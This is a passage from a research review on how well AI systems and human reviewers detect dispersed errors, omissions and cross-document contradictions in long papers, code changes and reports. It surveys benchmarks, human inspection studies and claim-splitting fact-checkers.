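A wrong date, a bad step in a proof and an agent's mistaken tool call each occur in one place. In a long document or a large program, some errors exist only in the relation between two passages, and others are omissions. The best systems now find most of the errors planted in scientific papers of up to 20 pages. They do worse when the evidence is in another document, and sometimes none of them detects an omission. Many tests also score detectors as if every error had one location, which makes results on omissions and errors involving two passages hard to interpret.

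### Distant evidence, contradictions and omissions

Suppose a paper's abstract gives a speed-up of 2.5× for a new method, but a table ten pages later gives run times of 90 seconds before and 40 seconds after, which is a speed-up of 2.25×. The abstract looks fine until the reader reaches the table. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes planted errors of this kind, in which a paper's text gives a 2.5× speed-up while its results still give 2.25×. The correct span to label is the number in the abstract. That one label describes the error well, although a useful comment would also cite the table.

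A contradiction can be harder to label. Suppose a medical report's methods section says that the study followed patients for 12 months, but its results section describes their health at 18 months. Both lengths are plausible, and nothing else in the report shows which is right. A correct label marks both passages and notes that they conflict. Labelling only the methods section would imply that the results section is right, which no reader could know. Scoring against that label would also penalise a detector for quoting the results section, even if its comment described the same conflict. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they plant a contradiction by editing one passage, because they know which passage they edited.

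An omission has no location in the text. Suppose a report on a drug trial says that 200 patients enrolled, gives results for 160, and never mentions the other 40. If those patients left because the drug made them ill, the report's conclusion may be wrong, even though every sentence is true and no two sentences conflict. The missing explanation could have gone in the methods, the results or a footnote. A correct answer would name the missing information and cite the passages that show it is needed, which here are the two patient counts. If researchers create training examples by deleting the explanation and labeling the sentences around the gap as errors, they teach a detector to flag correct text.

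Contradictions and omissions are both dispersed errors, since no single part of the text contains them.

### Real errors in published papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 91 errors that scientists had admitted in 83 of their own papers. Each error led to a correction or a retraction. The papers average about 12,900 tokens, and the longest has over 46,000. A model reads a whole paper, including the figures, and lists the errors it finds, giving the location and a description of each. It gets credit only if both match a known error.

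OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, 10.1%, with 3.1% precision. At o3's rates, a model would find about 19 of the 91 errors and raise almost 300 other flags, three to four per paper. The precision would be higher if some of those flags were real errors that nobody had admitted. But in case studies with experts, Son and colleagues found only one such error, a surface area given in the wrong unit.

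Up to half of SPOT's errors require comparing different parts of a paper. Eighteen are values that don't match across text, tables and figures, and 27 involve reused or manipulated images. A reused image can look normal until the reader sees it again under a different label. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the image errors, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the image errors. Overall recall therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors.

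SPOT probably contains few errors of omission. Son and colleagues started from public complaints about papers and kept only those that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table. A complaint that a paper never explains something would often fail that test.

To detect a contradiction, a model has to find two passages that seem to conflict and then work out whether they describe the same thing. In one of its false flags, o3 compared the right passages but got the second step wrong. A chemistry paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 M (moles per litre), but its experiments used acid at 0.2 M. The lower figures were for the final mixture, and the higher one was for the acid before mixing. The paper stated the lower figures only once and didn't show the calculation that connects them to the higher one.

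Newer models do better on at least some of SPOT's errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's tool on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%), and the tool, which makes many calls, found 26 (89.7%). They compare these results with o3's 21.1%, while noting that their grader was more lenient. However, the 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including the image errors, none of which o3 found. o3's 62.6% on equation and proof errors is a fairer comparison, although o3 had four attempts and a stricter grader. Models have probably improved since 2025, but by less than a rise from 21% to 55% suggests.

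Jayaram and colleagues don't give the tool's precision on SPOT. When they offered it to researchers about to submit papers to two conferences, 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

### Errors planted in papers

Planted errors are easier to collect than real ones. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an early test, researchers wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and asked GPT-4 to find the errors. One paper claimed that searching a sorted list of *m* numbers takes at least √*m* comparisons in the worst case, though a standard method needs only about log *m*. The error was in the paper's main claim, and the evidence against it was common knowledge, so GPT-4 didn't have to compare distant passages.

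*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 test cases, each a full-length machine learning paper with one planted error. A language model picked one of the paper's main claims and changed the text to undermine it, editing several passages if necessary so that the paper still made sense. Detectors could return up to ten excerpts, with the most suspicious first. The best detector, GPT-5, matched the error with its top excerpt in 9.0% of cases and with at least one of its ten excerpts in 39.1%.

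The scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded every error that was found by the same model that planted it. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived up to that point. The scores therefore show how models compare on hard errors, and recall on a natural mix of errors could be much higher.

The scoring handles spread-out errors better than a single label would. For each error, a model listed every passage the change affected, and a detector got credit for matching any of them. In the example of the 12-month and 18-month studies, quoting either section would count. But a detector can also get credit for quoting one of those passages for the wrong reason, without noticing any conflict.

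Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly stopped too early. It was allowed ten excerpts but typically returned four, and its accuracy levelled off after the fourth at just under 20%. GPT-5 typically returned nine, and its accuracy was still rising at ten. Part of the accuracy gap may reflect how many problems each model tended to list.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in versions of 257 papers from AI conferences. For each paper, a language model drew a graph that linked the main claims to the evidence, methods and minor claims behind them. Review systems found fewer contradictions in statements that were more links away from a main claim.

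Teo and colleagues measure how serious a contradiction is by the number of links in the argument between it and the main claim, so they found that systems tend to miss the less important errors. This isn't evidence that detection gets worse with distance in the text, because an implementation detail on page one can be six links from the main claim and a key result on page nine can be one link away. A direct test of distance in the text would put the same two conflicting sentences one page apart in one copy of a paper and ten pages apart in another.

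A planted contradiction can also leave local clues. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. A detector might flag such a passage because it reads oddly, without comparing it with the passage it contradicts.

Omissions leave fewer clues than other errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions made by deleting information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false positives, which matter especially for omissions. Every paper leaves out countless details, so a system could catch many planted omissions by flagging everything that is missing.

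It's unclear how often omissions and other dispersed errors occur in practice. Litvak says nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the errors in real papers.

### When the evidence is in another document

Sometimes the text that disproves a statement isn't in the document. A paper might cite an earlier study as finding an effect when that study found none. The error is in one sentence, but to catch it the detector needs the earlier study's findings, either from its training data or by looking up the study.

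Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, included errors like this among the 357 they planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The others were mathematical errors, numerical errors, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the body. They spread each paper's errors over three copies, so no copy contained more than four errors. One of the twelve systems they tested was their own reviewer, Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers and checks claims against them.

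The table shows the share of planted errors that each system found. The first three systems had long, detailed instructions based on Skepthical's.

| System | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 57.8% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
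| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 26.7% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector (14B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer (8B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Skepthical found far more of the citation errors in astrophysics than any other system, but it had no advantage in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think that the models had already learned much of the machine learning literature. They judged that general knowledge was enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

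Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers too, but its logs show no downloads, so a detector with access to distant evidence may still fail to use it. Claude Code did write Python scripts to check calculations, and it found 91.1% of the number errors in astrophysics, compared with 79.1% for the same model without tools.

The team used only papers of 20 pages or fewer, so these results don't show how performance changes with length. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 45.2% when given the detailed instructions. The papers and the model were the same, so changing the prompt alone can affect the detection rate more than most of the declines with length described so far. This makes it risky to infer an effect of length by comparing one benchmark with another.

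False positive rates are just as hard to compare, because studies define a false flag differently. On papers with no planted errors, Zubeldia and colleagues counted a flag as false only if a check by software or a panel of models rejected it. By this measure, under 10% of most systems' flags were false. SPOT counted every flag that didn't match an admitted error as false, which is one reason o3's precision there was 6.1%. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and 2.8% counted as false. Under SPOT's rule, all 106 would have counted as false, because none matched a known error.

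### Reviewers trained on reviews

Most of the systems in these tests are prompted general-purpose models, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of training on short examples. The exceptions are the two small open models at the bottom of the table, which their developers fine-tuned for reviewing. Both found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

Short training text is unlikely to explain why OpenReviewer misses errors, since it was trained on about 79,000 reviews of papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Human reviewers often discuss whether a paper is new, important and clearly written, but they may rarely point out a wrong sign in an equation. A model that imitates their reviews would do the same. A detector can therefore fail on long documents because its training examples identified few specific errors, even if those examples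 were long.

Small size may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reviewer tested on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. It caught 27% of the errors. A review system built on a 397-billion-parameter model caught 21%, and reviewers fine-tuned on example reviews caught 5% or fewer. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned reviewers have trouble with inconsistencies between sections. ProReviewer itself often overlooked numbers that didn't agree. In some cases, it recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review, so counting the notes would have raised its recall.

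### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A review can correctly say that a paper's conclusions are unsupported without identifying the problem. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between detecting an error and identifying it. They used five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, Python programming and the constructed language Lojban, with some questions on law and surgery. Experts checked the solutions and described the errors. A model first had to say whether a solution was correct, then name the flaw if there was one.

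The table gives the best model's score on each task. The F1 score in the second column measures how well the model identifies correct solutions. The last column gives a comparison score for naming the flaw.

| Task | Correct or flawed (F1) | Named the flaw | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 93.7 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 79.9 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
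| University-level mathematics | 87.2 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about Python programs | 97.0 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| Flawed arguments with the right verdict | – | 40.1% | 26.4% (human experts) |

The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them in a given row isn't meaningful. The ranking of models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at distinguishing correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the flaw.

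The last row covers arguments that were right about whether a program worked but had faulty reasoning. Models and experts both did badly on these. Recchia and colleagues suggest that flaws are easier to find when the final answer is wrong, presumably because the wrong answer is a sign that there are flaws to find. A long report can contain many errors and still have a sound overall conclusion, which gives a detector no such sign.

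For science, the comparison score comes from giving o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asking it to describe the first error. Even then, its answer matched that of the person who wrote the flawed solution only 78.5% of the time. So people and models can locate an error differently even in a short text.

The *FindTheFlaws* solutions with labels on every sentence average only 10 to 13 sentences, though Recchia and colleagues call the solutions long-form. The dataset is therefore better evidence about naming errors than about finding them in long text. Its programming tasks use solutions to single, self-contained problems, so they don't test whether detectors find errors that span several files.

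### Code changes that span several files

Programmers usually review a change to a program by reading a diff, which lists the added and deleted lines. But the evidence that a change is wrong is often in a file the diff doesn't show. Suppose a function returns a waiting time in seconds, and a programmer changes it to return milliseconds. The new code and its documentation are correct, but another file that nobody edited still treats the result as seconds. The program now waits 30,000 seconds, more than eight hours, instead of 30.

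When a function changes but the code that calls it in another file doesn't, the two files contradict each other, and a programmer could fix the problem in either one. A correct finding names both the function and the code that calls it. If a benchmark labels only the changed line, a reviewer that flags the outdated caller looks wrong. If it labels only the caller, a reviewer that sees only the diff can't succeed.

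The evidence of an error in code can also be far from the error itself. A new function might charge 15% tax when a settings file gives the rate as 20%. An error can be an omission too. A function might close a user's account without canceling its active logins, so anyone already signed in can keep using it. No line is wrong, so a reviewer has to know that the program should cancel the logins, a requirement that may be in a design document or in a similar function elsewhere.

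CriticGPT reviewed one block of code at a time, so it couldn't have found most errors like these. A reviewer with access to the whole codebase can search for every place that calls a changed function, but given how Claude Code behaved on the astrophysics papers, its logs are worth checking to see whether it did.

Companies that run code reviewers on their own or their customers' software can easily count the findings for each change. Larger changes usually produce more findings, but the reviewer may still be catching a smaller share of the bugs in them. Suppose that small changes contain an average of 0.5 bugs and large ones contain 10, and that the reviewer catches 80% of the bugs in small changes and 40% in large ones. It then reports an average of 0.4 real bugs per small change and 4 per large change, which is ten times as many even though its recall is half as high.

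The share of changes with at least one finding is no better a guide. If bugs occur independently at these rates, the reviewer finds something in about 33% of small changes and 98% of large ones, even without false alarms.

Companies can also ask programmers which findings were correct. This measures precision, which matters because programmers soon ignore a tool that wastes their time. But it doesn't measure recall, since nobody rates the bugs that the reviewer missed. To estimate how recall varies with the size of a change, a company could plant the same bugs in small and large changes, or count the bugs that turn up later in code the reviewer had passed. Bugs that turn up later are more realistic than planted ones, but counting them leaves out every bug that nobody has noticed yet. Contradictions between rarely used files are especially likely to go unnoticed, so the recall estimate would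 probably be too high for the errors that are hardest to find.

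## Human studies of error-finding in long responses

A benchmark labelled by people leaves out the errors those people missed. People marked the errors in DeltaBench, Hard2Verify and TRAIL, and judged the quality of CriticGPT's critiques. An AI system labelled the long answers for the probe experiments, but a person had to check a sample of its labels. If people find a smaller share of the errors in longer outputs, detectors trained on their labels will learn to accept some errors, and tests that use those labels will count some correct flags as false alarms.

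Researchers have run few experiments on how length affects people's ability to find errors, and the most direct one used responses no longer than a paragraph. Software engineers have studied error-finding in much longer material since the 1970s, but mostly through records of ordinary reviews, where other factors varied along with length.

### Responses of 42 to 150 words

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 working adults 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. Each question came with a response from GPT-5 that worked through the problem and ended in a yes or no, and participants had to say whether the response was correct. One question quotes a statement that free speech is important in modern society. It then asks whether the statement assumes that free speech hasn't always been an important part of democracy. (It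 doesn't, because the statement contains nothing about history.)

Eight of the responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the final conclusion but not the reasoning before it. They sorted the responses into thirds by length. The paper doesn't give the cut-offs, but the median response had 70 words and the longest had 150. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

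| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 24.5% (13–42%) | 54.2% (36–71%) | 30.7% (17–49%) |
| AI right | 71.5% (53–85%) | 81.1% (72–88%) | 79.5% (54–93%) |

Participants usually agreed with the AI. They rejected 24.5% of wrong short responses and 28.5% of correct ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. They did only slightly better on long responses, rejecting 30.7% of wrong ones and 20.5% of correct ones. They clearly noticed errors only in medium-length responses.

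Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length responses would be best. They suggest that responses of this length give people enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them. This is plausible for the kind of error the researchers planted, which a reader could catch by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the steps. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A very short response has few steps for the conclusion to contradict, and a longer one gives the reader more to keep in mind.

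But the pattern could also come from the choice of questions. Each of the three groups had only two or three of the seven wrong responses, and the questions differed between groups, so one confusing question could change a group's score a lot. The statistical model included a baseline difficulty for each question, but this can't help much with so few questions. The intervals already overlap, and they may be too narrow because the model had no similar term for participants. Rewriting the same response at three lengths would have been a better test.

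The "long" responses in this experiment are also much shorter than a long report. A 150-word response is about 200 tokens, the minimum response length in Long-form RewardBench, and the average DeltaBench solution is more than 20 times as long. The experiment is decent evidence that people often accept a wrong answer even when they have only a paragraph to check, but it provides almost no evidence about how well they find errors forty pages into a report.

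### How much people can inspect, and how fast

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) reported substantial gains in quality and productivity from formal inspections, in which several people with set roles check a design or a program. Other organisations adopted the method and recorded what they found.

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Only 16% were of code, and the rest were of documents such as requirements, designs and test plans. In an average inspection, five people spent a total of 28 hours on 35 pages and found 17 defects. Teams found fewer defects per page when they inspected more pages at once. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1981 IBM report in which Buck found a similar decline for code.

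Inspectors can find fewer defects per page in longer documents without missing more, because those documents may have contained fewer defects per page to begin with. The number found per page would also fall with length if the total number found were unrelated to length. The same problem affects a popular rule against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once, which comes from an industry article on CMCrossroads and is based on a steep drop in defects found per line above 200 lines.

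The Jet Propulsion Laboratory also limited meetings to two hours, so a team with more pages had to go faster. If speed causes the decline, people can check a long output as well as a short one by taking proportionally more time, but more time won't be enough if the cause is fatigue.

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, tried to separate the effect of reviewers' effort from the effect of the material's size in 340 reviews at Lucent, a telecoms company. The hours that reviewers spent preparing were a better predictor of how many defects they found than the size of the material was. For code, preparation had a standardised effect of 0.56, while size had a statistically insignificant effect of 0.13. Some of the causation may run the other way, since a reviewer who keeps finding defects will probably spend longer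 on the review.

Reviewers prepared only a little more for larger items, and the extra effort levelled off as size increased. Laitenberger and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, though deadlines could have the same effect. The median code review covered 1,450 lines. Reviews usually had three reviewers, and a combined eight hours of preparation was at the high end. With that much time, each reviewer would have had to read about 540 lines an hour to get through all the code.

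That is probably too fast. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after adjusting for developer ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

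*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes a larger difference at one organisation. Programmers reviewing their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while peer reviewers working at just over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't explain all of the difference, because the peers hadn't written the code and were less likely to repeat the original programmer's misunderstanding.

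Even at the slower rate of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 100 hours to read a 20,000-line codebase once, and might still miss nearly half of the defects.

### Larger changes and later files

Modern code review is less formal, but it produces much larger datasets. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that each involved several files. The odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file, or about 60% over ten additional files. Reviewers may have given each file less attention, but large changes may also include more files that need no comment.

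The relation between size and missed bugs was less consistent. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix changed it. The rate was over 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than 20. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones overload them. This resembles the result for medium-length AI responses, but I wouldn't treat the two as confirming each other, because the measure seems too broad (most files count as buggy under it) and depends on how many bugs the files had before review.

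There is better evidence that people check later material less well. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 106 participants reviewed code changes in several files. They were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than one in the last. People who read a long report from start to finish could also miss more errors near the end.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares security defects that reviewers of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, caught with ones they missed. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how many defects each change contained. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, which was the strongest of nine predictors, and more likely to catch it when they spent longer on the review. The number of directories reflects a change's spread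 as well as its size, so the result fits the idea that people also have trouble finding dispersed errors.

### Code by people and reports by AI

The limits on reading speed should also apply to AI outputs, since they depend on the reader. Most of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's inspections covered documents, so they partly resemble checking an AI report. But the most common defects were unclear wording, faulty logic, omissions and inconsistencies, which people can often find by reading the document carefully. Checking a factual claim in an AI report can require searching other papers, so the laboratory's average of 1.1 staff hours to find a defect is probably too low an estimate for such reports.

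Reviewers of human code also have advantages that people checking AI outputs often lack. In the Chromium OS project, reviewers caught more security defects when they had reviewed the same file before or had often exchanged reviews with the author. Their overall reviewing experience didn't help. Someone hired to label one AI report after another doesn't have that familiarity.

Fluent writing may make errors harder to find. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier work in which an assertive tone distorted people's estimates of the number of factual errors in a response. In the paper's own tests on long factual responses, AI annotators with checking tools agreed with the known answers more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue may explain the human annotators' lower agreement.

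### How reliable the labels are

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts check long research reports written by AI agents. The experts were PhD students who had published in the relevant areas. Each wrote research questions in their own specialty, picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about, and checked about 40 claims from each report. A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, including false claims made by altering real sentences. The experts knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

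The experts scored 60.8%. Four fifths of the hidden claims were false, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 80% if the scoring only distinguished supported claims from unsupported ones. On the same assumption, the experts missed at least about a quarter of the false claims, and about half if they judged all the true ones correctly.

*DeepFact* doesn't compare short and long reports, so length may not be why the experts did badly. In a pilot, though, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues saw annotators concentrate well on the first several claims and then get worse as the session went on. They report no measurements of this decline, but it matches the plateau at Lucent and the result for later files.

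The experts' score rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong AI agents. No control group rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each claim again. If the AI agents persuade experts to accept a mistake, a detector built on a similar model may also be marked correct for making the same mistake.

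### What the labels cost

The experts spent more than 400 hours on a test set of 621 claims, or roughly 40 minutes per claim over all the rounds. At that rate, one person would need about 200 hours for a report with 300 claims. A typical claim would probably take less time, because the researchers deliberately sampled important and risky ones, but they say a single difficult claim can take hours.

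Annotators had a much simpler task in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026). They read each reply once, without consulting outside sources, and took a median of 50 seconds for replies that passed and 85 seconds for those that failed. The table compares these times with others from the report so far.

| What people checked | Amount of material | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
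| Agent replies | One message | 50–85 seconds |
| Who&When failures | Up to 130 steps | About 27 minutes |
| Claims in *DeepFact* | One claim, several rounds | About 40 minutes |
| Code, for comparison with CriticGPT | One block of code | About 50 minutes |
| TRAIL research trajectories | About 287,000 tokens | About 110 minutes |
| Hard2Verify proofs | About 9 steps | About 2.5 hours |

Labelling time depends far more on what the labeller has to check than on length, and it rises much more slowly than the amount of text. TRAIL's annotators took about 30 minutes for their first pass through a research trajectory, or over 9,000 tokens a minute. Some of that text may be repeated or machine-formatted, but nobody can read that fast, so they must have skimmed much of it.

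Four verification rounds of about 20 minutes each took up the rest of the time. Reviewers changed only a small share of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues treat as a sign of high agreement. This is weak evidence that the list of errors is complete, because the reviewers were revising existing labels, which is easier than finding errors the first annotator had missed.

Agreement between independent labellers is more useful, but there is little data on how it changes with length. The TrajErrBench annotators agreed less often on long programming runs than on shorter customer service runs, but the tasks differed too. People can also disagree badly about where errors are when they don't have a whole codebase to read. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in summaries, and the overlap between their marks gave an F1 of only 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the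 material and scoring method.

Errors that labellers miss can also make a good detector appear to get worse as outputs get longer. Suppose labellers find 80% of the errors in short outputs and 50% of those in long ones, while a perfect detector finds every error and raises no false alarms. Measured against the labels, the detector's precision would be 80% on short outputs and 50% on long ones, because the errors the labellers missed would count as false alarms. A detector that had learned to miss exactly the same errors as the labellers would score 100% on both.

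Dataset builders could estimate how many real errors their labels miss at each output length by hiding known errors among the items, as *DeepFact* does, and including outputs of several lengths. Placing some of these errors near the start and others near the end would also show whether labellers lose concentration. This would cost far less than labelling everything again.

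## Experiments with splitting and repeated checking

If a detector fails on long outputs, developers can train it on long or mixed examples, or they can split the outputs into pieces of a size it already handles. They can also run several checks on the same output and reject it if any check finds a fault. In tests on mathematical proofs, splitting and repeated checking both caught more errors than a single reading. Splitting is less reliable for factual text, because a claim's meaning can change outside its original paragraph.

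### Fact-checking one claim at a time

*FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this method, including that every fact matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. A text can also score well by making very few claims.

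SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) came out in 2024 along with the LongFact questions that Obeso and colleagues used for their probes. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it checks each fact with GPT-3.5 and Google searches instead of a fixed source. It also reports F1@K, which rewards an answer for including more supported facts, up to a target of K. Recall in F1@K measures how much an answer covers, not the share of errors the checker found.

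Searching the web for every fact is expensive, so *FactAlign* (2024) describes a cheaper version that looks facts up in Wikipedia. Its counts of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but its counts of unsupported facts, which matter most to an error detector, had a correlation of only 0.82.

Here is how such a system might check an invented paragraph:

Westbrook Library opened in 1931 and is the second-largest library in the county, after the Harlow branch. Its architect described three visits to the site in his letters, although according to local legend he never went there.

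Suppose the library really opened in 1932 and the rest is true.

1. **Extract the claims.** A careless system might produce "Westbrook Library opened in 1931", "It is the largest library in the county", "Its architect never visited the site" and "His letters describe three visits".
2. **Restore missing context.** The second claim needs the library's name and the exception for Harlow. The third needs "according to local legend", because without those words it asserts something that the paragraph denies.
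3. **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches for passages about each claim.
4. **Judge.** A language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. **Combine.** Three of the four claims are true, so the paragraph scores 75%, and the system flags the opening date.

Without the second step, a perfect judge would flag the first three claims. The paragraph would score 25%, and two of the three flags would be false alarms.

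Current systems handle the second step in different ways. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model restore context before splitting a sentence, and lets it stop and report that a sentence can't stand alone. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, attach the context as separate labels. In their example, France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. The population is the core claim, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, TriQua marks the year as wrong and still gives credit for the rest.

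### How often splitting damages a claim

TriQua extracted 10,032 claims from 200 LongFact answers, or about 50 per answer. A language model judged that 1.5% of the claims didn't match what the answer said and that 4.6% depended on missing context. That is about three faulty claims per answer, and each could cause a false alarm or hide an error. RefChecker, an older system that allows no qualifiers, misrepresented the text in 0.5% of its claims from short biographies but in 7.1% of those from LongFact.

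People who checked other systems by hand found damage at similar rates. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), 13 of 410 claims made no sense without context, and one misstated the original. For *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary answers, reviewers found problems in 11 of 120 segments, including five shifts in meaning. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006, but the average can stay the same while a detector flags the wrong claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a claim altered during extraction may be true even though it misrepresents the original. A false statement in the output would then pass the check.

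The same caution applies to TriQua's agreement with people. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91 and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average. These figures measure agreement on the share of each biography that is right, so two checkers could both score a biography at 80% and still disagree about which facts are wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with a model that judged whole claims directly, but only on short claims that came with evidence. With Qwen3.5-397B, direct judgement had an F1 of 86.2% and TriQua 85.9%. With a smaller Qwen model, direct judgement scored 87.6% and TriQua 83.5%. TriQua was too strict because it rejects a claim if any part of it fails. Similarly, *MiniCheck* had reported two years earlier, in 2024, that GPT-4's results barely changed when it checked two to four smaller facts per claim,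 at two to four times the cost.

Splitting may still help when it leads to better evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence with each smaller claim gave almost no benefit there, and F1 fell by about 7 points on another dataset. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) describes splitting as a trade-off between accuracy gains and added noise.

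These comparisons don't show whether splitting helps on long text. The one-sentence claims were already short enough for the model, so splitting them could add noise but couldn't solve a length problem. On the biographies, Liu and colleagues compared TriQua only with other systems that also split the text.

### The same proofs, whole and in pieces

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the direct comparison on mathematical proofs in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They had a language model rewrite each proof as modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checked each module in a separate call, which included the premises and conclusions of any modules the argument relied on, but not their proofs. A final call reviewed all the reported errors and decided which were serious enough to count. The checking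 calls stayed about the same length however long the proof was.

Barkallah and colleagues compared checking a proof in parts with having the same model read the whole proof. On Hard2Verify, both methods had found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs each, but checking in parts flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong per proof.

They also used 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. On these papers, the split version found more of the errors and raised fewer flags that didn't match a known error, though both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. Splitting therefore increased recall only on the longer material. We'd expect this if length is part of the problem, but the difference could also arise because research papers are harder than competition solutions.

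The third test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems. Expert referees had described 24 errors in them. One run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors when it checked modules and 54% when it read whole proofs, a difference of only about three errors. Precision was almost the same (77% and 76%). Repeating the module checks raised recall to 71%, while repeating the whole-proof check barely raised it.

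Some of the improvement comes from stating the premises of each part, which helps even when the input stays long. In one variant on Hard2Verify, the model rewrote each proof as modules but checked them all in a single call. This did worse than checking the modules separately but better than checking the original proof. Checking the original steps one at a time, without rewriting them, also did worse than the full method.

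### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a fault

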